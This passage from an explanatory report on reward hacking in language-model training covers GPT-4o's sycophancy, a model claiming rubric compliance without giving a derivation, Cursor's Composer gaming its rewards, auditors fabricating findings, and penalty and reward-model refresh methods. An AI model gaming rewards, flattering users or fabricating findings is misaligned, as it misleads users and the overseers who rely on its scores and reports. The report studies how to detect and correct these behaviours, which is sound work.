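One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. In the paper's excerpt, the first model described a derivation without giving one, and wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer a perfect score of 1.000. The second model wrote out equations and scored 0.648.

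Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge regraded only 75.2% of that model's responses, and these lost an average of about 0.57 each. The second model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that the new instructions were fair to honest answers, because the judge regraded so few of its responses.

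The first model started out by imitating answers written to satisfy a rubric, which may have encouraged the habit. The 75.2% figure therefore applies only to one training method at one late training step, and Huang and colleagues' model may have had a very different rate.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

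OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

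Individually harmless changes can combine in this way when their effects on the reward add up. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several components, D is the same weighted sum of the gaps in each component. Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.30 lower than plain ones, and three new signals each score them 0.12 higher. D is −0.30 with the main reward alone, −0.18 with one new signal, −0.06 with two and +0.06 with all three. Flattery starts to spread once all three are added, even though separate tests of each signal would have shown it declining. If adding the signals also reduces the weight of the main reward, D becomes positive sooner. The real update was more complicated because some of its changes were not reward signals.

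OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, and the users seemed to like the update. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The update had added this kind of feedback to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings would tend to do well in the test.

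Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable measurements, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The explanation for the sycophancy rests on weaker evidence than the one for the goblins. OpenAI reports neither a rate of sycophantic responses nor a comparison showing which reward component favoured them. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it could not separate their effects.

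### Comparing outputs with and without the trait

The goblin investigation suggests a procedure for tracing any trait that developers can detect. They first need a detection rule, such as a word search or a question for a judge. They then collect many rollouts for the same prompts, separate those with the trait from those without it, and compare the two groups' average scores on each reward component. The prompts are kept the same because GRPO also compares rollouts for the same prompt.

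Here are invented results for a model that has started mentioning goblins:

| Reward component | Weight | Mean score with goblins | Mean score without | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Playful style | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The weighted gaps add up to D = +0.04, and the style reward accounts for the increase. At this rate, the share of the idealised policy's outputs that contain goblins would rise from 2% to 50% in about 97 steps.

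A higher average score for answers with goblins does not prove that the goblins caused it, since those answers may also contain more jokes. Deleting the goblin and scoring the answer again tests whether the goblin itself raised the score. Shao and colleagues ran a version of this test in their Python experiments, which took more compute because they changed the reward and trained the model again.

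The next step is to track how often the trait appears across types of prompt and stages of training. A high rate in one setting suggests that the cause is a reward or dataset specific to that setting, and a parallel rise in other settings suggests that the trait has transferred. The rate before reinforcement learning shows whether the model already had the habit. These checks are useful because comparing scores can fail to reveal a cause. Under a coin-toss reward, for example, no reward component favours Python, so the 65% rate at the start and the clipping experiments were more informative.

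The comparison also becomes harder once a trait is nearly universal. If each answer has an independent 95.6% chance of containing Python, almost half of all groups of 16 will have Python in every answer. Rollouts saved from earlier in training are then more useful than current ones.

All of this requires a developer to have a trait in mind. Huang and colleagues instead began with responses that had received unusually high rewards and read them to see what they had in common. This can reveal a habit that nobody suspected, but only if the habit raises the reward noticeably, so it would miss mentions of goblins that add only a few hundredths to a score.

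### How many outputs to read

A developer who reads outputs at random can miss a rare habit entirely. If a fraction p of outputs has the trait, the chance that n independent outputs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the number needed to see the trait at least once with 95% probability:

**n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

| Frequency of the trait | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
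| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same formula applies when a sample contains no examples of the trait. Someone who reads 300 outputs without finding it can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 1%. Reading enough outputs is usually harder than producing them. DeepSeek's run generated 3,000 in about six steps, but reading them at one minute each would take a person 50 hours.

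Knowing where a habit occurs greatly reduces the number of responses needed to find it. Suppose goblins appear in 4% of Nerdy responses and never elsewhere. If Nerdy responses make up 2.5% of the total, goblins appear in 1 in 1,000 responses overall, and a random sample needs about 3,000 responses to be very likely to include one. A sample of only Nerdy responses needs about 75. For the same reason, a habit can be absent from 3,000 rollouts of a handful of prompts but appear quickly with other prompts.

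Detecting a change in how often a trait appears takes more outputs than finding one example of it. If a word goes from 1 in 1,000 responses to 2.75 in 1,000, a rise of 175%, samples of 3,000 responses before and after would contain about 3 and 8 examples on average, a difference that chance could produce. With 30,000 responses in each sample, the expected counts are 30 and about 83, and the rise is clear.

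Even a reader who sees the trait may not recognise it as a problem. OpenAI remarked that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The individual response contains no obvious error, so the change can be detected only by counting the trait across many responses and comparing the result with an earlier model. If the trait appears in a proportion p of outputs, and a reader who sees it reports it with probability r, the number of outputs needed to make a report likely rises to about 3 ÷ (p × r). For a trait found in 1 in 1,000 outputs that readers report one time in ten, this is 30,000 outputs.

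A program can search millions of outputs for particular words, but someone has to choose the words first. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in November 2025 because one researcher had happened to notice a few. A language model can look for oddities without a list of words, but it can also miss them. The judge model in Wang and colleagues' experiment read the empty derivation in full and gave it a perfect score.

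Anyone who read three of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers had about a 96% chance of seeing Python code. Even so, many research groups had based their conclusions about reinforcement learning on Qwen models before Shao and colleagues connected the code with the gains from training on meaningless rewards.

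## Adding and tuning penalties during a run

Once developers know which trait is spreading, the most direct correction is to lower the reward for outputs that have it. A penalty that is too small does not stop the trait, and one that is defined too loosely also removes behaviour that users want.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward:

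**language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought**

*DeepSeek-R1* reports adding this share directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning tasks and general requests. If a correct answer earns 1, a chain of thought with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05, and one written entirely in the wrong language loses as much as a wrong answer. Because the reward is a share, a model can also raise it by writing more. Fifty stray words lower the reward by 0.05 in a chain of 1,000 words but by only 0.025 in a chain of 2,000. The formula also makes no exception for reasoning that needs a second language, such as working out how to translate a Chinese poem.

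DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Language consistency gradually got worse without the reward but stayed stable throughout training with it. The reward made little difference to the model's performance in mathematics and slightly worsened its coding. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used the reward and also filtered out mixed-language reasoning when it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of fine-tuning.

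### Loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor trained Composer 2 with penalties for some faults it had foreseen, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also monitored the model for new behaviours and occasionally added rewards to counter them. For example, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor does not say how often either behaviour occurred, what caused it or what the added rewards were.

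Composer 2's length penalty may have contributed. It grows with a weighted total of effort, which includes reasoning tokens, tokens in tool calls, and the number of calls and turns. If text in comments counted for less than text in the reasoning, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty. A single terminal command can also combine several operations that would otherwise take separate calls. The penalty has this form, where x is the total effort and k and q set the curvature:

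**length penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))**

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, but three more units add only about 0.30 if the model has already used 99. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would answer easy requests quickly and still work for a long time on hard ones.

Cursor describes the incentives more fully in two other cases, both from training on real users' reactions. It collects users' responses to the current version of Composer, turns them into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by producing a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. A failed attempt makes similar attempts less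 probable and the alternatives more probable. Broken calls were among those alternatives, and training never made them less probable because a discarded example causes no update. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other loophole was that Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If the user accepts the edit with probability a, editing earns 2a − 1 on average, so asking earns more whenever a is below 50%. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward reversed the incentive as edits became rarer, and without a change the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the shift through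 monitoring and stabilised the rate by modifying the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues do not say what the modification was. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2 per question would lower the threshold from 50% to 40%, so the model would still ask about its most doubtful edits. A penalty of 1 would make asking pointless even when the request was unclear. The researchers chart the editing rate over time but do not report how often broken calls or unnecessary questions occurred, so the size of either improvement is unknown.

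The next version found further shortcuts. In some training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache, and once decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Monitoring agents helped Cursor find and diagnose these cases. Cursor does not say how often they occurred or describe a fix.

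### Replacing a score that keeps failing

Patching a reward is less useful if the score itself measures the wrong thing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were. They then planted behaviours in those models' instructions and gave a yes-or-no reward. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

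Both rewards scored each investigation on its own. Rosu and Wang replaced them with a judge that compares two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. A confident claim without evidence may score well on its own, but it looks weaker beside an investigation that tested the claim. Comparison alone does not discourage false positives, because if every investigated model has a planted behaviour, an auditor that always reports that one is present is never wrong. Rosu and Wang therefore used models with no planted behaviour for half of each training batch, and found that these cases were necessary to keep false positives low.

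The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. The model trained on yes-or-no rewards became aggressive and manipulative, and the one trained on concerning findings pressed its targets for confessions. The best auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the responses. Rosu and Wang changed the reward between training runs, and they do not report how often the auditors fabricated findings under the first two rewards.

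### How large the penalty must be

Let w be the penalty weight, the amount subtracted from the reward of every output that has the trait. It reduces the trait's reward advantage from D to D − w, so the trait declines only if w is larger than D. In the idealised policy, its log-odds then fall by w − D per step. Here is the effect on a trait with D = 0.05 that appears in 20% of outputs:

| Penalty weight | Reward advantage after the penalty | Steps until the trait falls to 1% |
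|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | +0.02 | Never; it keeps spreading |
| 0.05 | 0 | Never; it stays at 20% |
| 0.06 | −0.01 | 321 |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 64 |
| 0.50 | −0.45 | 7 |

A penalty slightly below D slows the trait's spread but doesn't prevent it, and the slowdown can look like partial success. A very large penalty suppresses the trait quickly but can outweigh the reward for doing the task correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 1.5, a wrong answer without the trait outscores a correct answer with it.

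Where GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty matters only in groups whose rewards also differ for other reasons.

A penalty has no effect in a group where all or none of the rollouts show the trait. With a trait frequency of p and G independent rollouts per group, the share of groups that contain rollouts both with and without it is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16:

| Frequency of the trait | Groups in which the penalty has an effect |
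|---|---|
| 99% | 15% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

A habit is therefore easier to correct when it appears in 20% of samples than when it appears in 99%. Removing the last traces is also slow, because most groups of samples then contain no examples of it.

An experiment with penalties added during training shows both the effect of a penalty and this residue. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model of psychologists' preferences. With that reward alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a run that also penalised faults by 0.5 each, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered this opening took effect. By the end,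 replies contained an average of more than four of the 20 listed faults in the run without penalties and fewer than two in the run with them.

The rarer faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. A constant penalty larger than D would keep driving the idealised trait towards zero, so these faults must have persisted for some other reason. Perhaps the judge missed some cases, or the reward model favoured the fault by more than 0.5 in some conversations. Baldo and colleagues did not test these explanations.

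Developers can also search for rare faults instead of waiting for them to turn up in a normal group of samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents *RePULSe*, a method that draws extra samples from a distribution concentrated on low-reward outputs and adapts that distribution as the policy changes. A separate training term directly lowers the probability of those samples while ordinary reinforcement learning continues.

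### Penalising one step of a long rollout

If one of an agent's hundreds of tool calls names a tool that doesn't exist, the agent receives an error message, carries on and may still finish the task. The mistake hardly changes the final reward, and penalizing the whole rollout also discourages the calls that worked.

Cursor addressed this in Composer 2.5 by giving feedback at the point of the mistake. It inserted a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, which made the model less likely to call the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid replacement. Training then moved the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but does not report how much any fault declined.

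*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a penalty that targets faulty segments of a rollout rather than the whole rollout. In a successful rollout, the method moves some credit from a segment with a malformed tool call to segments without detected errors. In a failed rollout, it punishes the faulty segment more and the others less.

Other developers make the reward conditional on good behaviour. In *MiRL* (2026), which corrects agents that work in a computer terminal, a judge reads the agent's first few steps after a point where a known misbehaviour occurred. A rollout earns a reward only if it passes the tests and avoids the misbehaviour. With a correct solution worth 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the two designs compare as follows:

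| Result | Reward with a subtracted penalty | Reward with both conditions required |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, avoids the fault | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the tests, shows the fault | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, avoids the fault | 0 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, shows the fault | −0.5 | 0 |

Rewarding a rollout only if it passes the tests and does not show the fault removes the need to choose a penalty weight, and a rollout that passes but shows the fault earns no reward. But when every rollout fails the tests, this design cannot teach the model to avoid the fault, whereas a subtracted penalty can.

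### Letting the trait's frequency set the weight

Developers rarely know D exactly, and it can change as the policy does. They can instead choose the highest rate they will accept and adjust the penalty weight after each step:

**new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (rate − target))**

The weight rises while the trait is more common than the target and falls when it is rarer. In optimisation theory, a weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violating a constraint is penalised. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as the standard method for training language models under constraints.

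Take a trait at 20% with D = 0.05, a target of 1%, a step size of 0.5 and an initial weight of zero. The first update adds 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.095. This is already more than D, so the trait starts to decline. In the idealised policy, with one weight update before each training step, the run continues like this:

| Update | Measured rate | New weight | Reward advantage after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
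| 1 | 20.0% | 0.095 | −0.045 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 0.268 | −0.218 |
| 6 | 8.3% | 0.422 | −0.372 |
| 9 | 2.7% | 0.470 | −0.420 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.474 | −0.424 |

The trait's rate falls below the target after 11 steps, but by then the weight is more than nine times D. The weight comes down slowly because even a rate of zero is only one percentage point below the target, which lowers the weight by just 0.005 per update. The weight takes nearly 90 more updates to return to 0.05, and by then fewer than one output in a billion has the trait. Reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the weight's peak to about 0.19, but the rate then takes almost 40 steps to reach the target.

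Learning such weights during language model training goes back to Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One part of the reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent. Raising either score helped up to a point, after which other measures of text quality declined. Their best-performing method used multipliers to bring each score to that point and hold it there.

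This method did better than fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long, but setting its limits 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the weights could be slow to adjust. With high momentum, where each update carries over part of the previous ones, the multipliers became "overly sticky" and stayed high after the model had met a constraint. The team reduced the momentum and kept the effective weights within fixed bounds. They tested the method on one small model and one task, and judged quality with automatic text measures instead of human ratings.

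*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) applies the same principle to reasoning models that write too much. Its multiplier rises when the average response is longer than a target and falls when it is shorter. Only responses above the target are penalised, because a bonus for short ones could teach the model to stop reasoning. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.1, a correct response of 9,000 tokens is 125% too long and receives a reward of 1 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.875. A wrong answer receives −1 whatever its length, because that is the lowest reward allowed.

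Li and colleagues compared adaptive weights with fixed ones on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and target length | Weight | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, 4,000 tokens | Fixed | −57.8% | −1.6 |
| 1.5B parameters, 4,000 tokens | Adaptive | −62.7% | +0.8 |
| 4B parameters, 12,000 tokens | Fixed | −18.4% | −2.1 |
| 4B parameters, 12,000 tokens | Adaptive | −26.2% | −1.0 |
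| 4B parameters, 8,000 tokens | Fixed | −38.3% | −5.7 |
| 4B parameters, 8,000 tokens | Adaptive | −38.4% | −5.5 |

The adaptive weight was clearly better in the first two comparisons but made almost no difference in the third, where the target was strict and accuracy fell by more than five points with either weight. Each comparison used only one fixed weight, so a better-chosen fixed weight might have matched the adaptive one.

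In the 1.5B run, the adaptive weight peaked at around step 150 and was close to zero by about step 450. The average response shrank from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target, and stayed there. Long responses did not earn extra reward for their length, which may be why they did not return when the penalty faded. A trait that still earned extra reward would start to spread again once the weight fell below D.

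The adaptive rule also has a theoretical problem. In the idealised example, the rate and the weight can keep overshooting in turn. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the usual guarantee covers only the averages of the policy and the multipliers over training, not their final values. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that developers cannot in practice average the parameters of a large model. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average violation exceeds a limit.

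For the trait above, a penalty with a fixed weight of 0.5 would bring the rate under 1% in eight steps and then switch off. It would switch on again whenever the rate exceeded 1%, keeping the idealised trait between about 0.6% and 1.1%. This avoids the long overshoot, but the developer has to know in advance that 0.5 is larger than D. With a weight of 0.03, the penalty would stay on and the trait would keep spreading. The adaptive rule would eventually reach a large enough weight by itself.

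### Penalties that remove too much

A penalty applies to every output its detection rule matches, however its weight is set. Suppose adding code raises a survey's score by 0.05, though nobody asked for it, and raises the score by 0.6 when the user requests a program. A penalty of 0.1 on all code outweighs the gain in surveys but not in programming tasks. A penalty of 0.7 outweighs both gains, so it removes code even when the user requests it.

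An adaptive weight can cause this damage automatically. If 30% of all outputs contain code that users requested, the measured rate starts at 30% or higher. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by at least 0.145 per update at first and passes 0.6 at about the fifth update. It would keep rising until requested code had almost disappeared. The detection rule should therefore flag only outputs containing code that the user did not request, and the developer should track requested code separately to check that the model still produces it.

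Detection errors have a similar effect. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean outputs, the measured rate cannot fall to 1%, and the weight keeps rising by about 0.005 per update even after the trait has gone. Li and colleagues keep their weight between 0 and 1, which at least stops the rise at 1.

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents whose actions can break rules without affecting whether the task succeeds, such as deleting files the task did not require them to touch. When they trained agents with a penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that takes no action breaks no rules. They recommend penalising specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, and keeping the reward for success as the main incentive. They also add a small reward for the correct alternative,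 such as checking a condition before acting, and include a few demonstrations so that the model tries this alternative early in training.

On real terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on success broke 3.71 rules per attempt. The same model trained with an added penalty for harmful commands broke 0.66. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so it had not simply become passive. The success rate was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Because both rates are so low, this is a weak test of whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand from knowledge of the tasks, and leave open how to find automatically which actions to penalise.

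## Retraining the reward model on current outputs

A penalty corrects only the faults that its detection rule describes. Developers can also have raters compare the policy's latest outputs, then retrain the reward model on the raters' choices. The raters don't have to name a fault, as long as they prefer the outputs without it.

### The retraining loop

In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and raters choose the better one in each pair. Developers then fit the reward model to these choices, often together with older ones, by minimising the average Bradley–Terry loss:

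**loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)**

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) gives the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.02 if the preferred response scores 4 points higher and about 4.02 if it scores 4 points lower, so refitting changes the reward model most on pairs it ranked wrongly by a wide margin. The policy then trains on the new scores until its outputs have changed enough to justify another round.

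Algorithms that reuse stored rollouts need an extra step when the reward model changes, because the stored rewards came from the older model. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes PEBBLE, a 2021 method that rescores its stored rollouts after each change. GRPO samples and scores new rollouts throughout training, so it can start using the new reward model without this step.

### Why a reward model fitted once goes wrong

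The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially response length, as the most common form of reward hacking. A reward model can cause this without making any mistakes on its training data, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the quality of an answer rises with its length up to 400 words and then falls. The policy starts by writing answers of 100 to 300 words, and in that range raters always prefer the longer of two answers. A simple reward model that adds 2 points per 100 words predicts all their choices.

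| Length in words | True quality | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 600 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| 800 | 0 | 17.5 |

Training pushes the policy towards 800-word answers, which receive the highest reward but are worthless. More comparisons of short answers would not help, because the reward model already predicts those correctly. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) made the general point that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's outputs generally do not produce the best reward model for the policy's later outputs.

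Comparisons of the current outputs help correct the reward model. Once the policy writes answers of 600 to 800 words, raters prefer the shorter answer in each pair, contrary to the reward model's scores. But if developers fit a straight line to the new comparisons alone, the score falls with length even among short answers, and the policy learns to write as little as possible. A more flexible model fitted to both sets of comparisons would place the best length somewhere between 300 and 600 words. Developers still need the old comparisons because they show that very short answers are bad.

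### Early experiments with frozen feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced this loop. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. The reward model and the agent trained at the same time. In one variant, the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning, using a program that chose according to the game's real score. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

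In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a better reward model would solve the problem. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model kept learning. They did much worse in three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, an annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the team saw some temporary drops in the real score but no persistent reward hacking.

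### How much refreshing should help

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality falls as a language model is optimised against a fixed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. Its choices supplied the training data for smaller reward models, which in turn trained the policies. The score from the small model kept rising during training, but the true score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the true score well:

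**true score = d × (α − β ln d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the score peaks at d = 10.3 and the improvement is gone by d = 28.

Gao and colleagues then calculated what should happen if developers replace the reward model at regular intervals. They assumed that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up. Using k reward models in turn, each for a distance of d ÷ k, then adds βd ln k to the final true score. For a policy that travels a total distance of 20 with the constants above, the formula predicts:

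| Reward models used | Distance covered with each | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Each doubling of the number of reward models adds about 4.2, but going from one to two takes one extra round of ratings, while going from four to eight takes four. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the intervals become very short. They also noted that refreshing does not recover the losses reflected in α, such as those from selecting responses that score well through random error.

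### Which choices mattered over several rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the loop at Anthropic to train a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, updating the reward model about once a week. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new policy each round instead of continuing with the previous one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they collected ratings on several versions of the policy at once.

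To check whether the gains came only from having more data, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set compared only outputs from early models, while the other drew equally on early models, models that picked the best of several responses, and policies already trained in the loop. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. Raters' choices also became harder to predict as the outputs improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between early outputs but only 67% of those between outputs from the loop.

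Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most systematic test of the loop's design in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds, using reward models with 70 million parameters. As in Gao's experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the raters; this one had 7 billion parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 training steps. They repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds.

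| Choice | Most effective option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | All rounds pooled | A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Reward model used for training | The newest one, if fitted to pooled comparisons | Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave little or no gain at this size |
| Starting point of the policy | The original model, every round | Continuing from the previous policy did worst |

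Pooling requires no extra ratings, but the fourth reward model takes four times as much computation to train as the first. Pooling seems to help mostly by providing more data, since a sample drawn from all four rounds but no larger than one round did little better than the newest comparisons alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A single round of 1,000 would fall below that threshold, although the threshold may not apply to Wolf's models, which are different.

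Fresh data also helped by itself. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even when their reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. Most designs gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them.

Restarting the policy discards what it has learned, including its bad habits. A policy that continued from the previous round instead, and was overoptimised again in the second round, did not recover. Its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The trait equation partly explains why recovery is slow. If a habit has spread from 2% of outputs to 98%, a new reward model that disfavours it as strongly as the old one favoured it needs just as many steps to reverse the spread.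 Wolf and colleagues point to another reason, the lack of variety in the policy's outputs after long optimisation. Starting each round partway between earlier policies produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

Gao's formula assumes that one policy continues through every refresh, and in its favourable cases each reward model is replaced before the true score peaks. Wolf and colleagues ran their rounds well past the peak, which would explain why their results seem to conflict with the formula. Developers who want to keep the same policy would therefore have to refresh earlier. Wolf and colleagues did not vary the length of a round, so their results do not show how much earlier.

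Evidence from video generation suggests that the interval can be short. *CoRe* (2026) reports that within a few hundred updates, a video model moved outside the range its fixed reward model could judge. Its outputs then received uniformly high scores that no longer reflected their quality. *CoRe* argues that collecting new ratings over several rounds is too slow for this setting, and instead updates the reward model along with the generator. For language models, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to collect comparisons of outputs close to the current policy's, but derives no rule for how many to collect.

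### Updating without new ratings

Ratings are slow and expensive, so several methods update the reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs:

**weight = (current probability of both responses) ÷ (original probability of both responses)**

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times as much. A few comparisons can get very large weights, so developers may raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 reduces 6 to about 2.4. The method outperformed standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, but it cannot make up for missing comparisons. In the length example, no comparison includes an answer of more than 300 words,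 so reweighting cannot teach the reward model that 800 words is too long.

*Cooper* (2025) creates new comparisons at every iteration. A rule selects one of the policy's correct answers as the preferred response, and another language model writes a bad answer as the rejected one. This works only for questions with checkable answers, and only the preferred response comes from the policy. If all the policy's correct answers are padded and the other model keeps the padding in the bad version, the reward model learns nothing about padding from the comparison.

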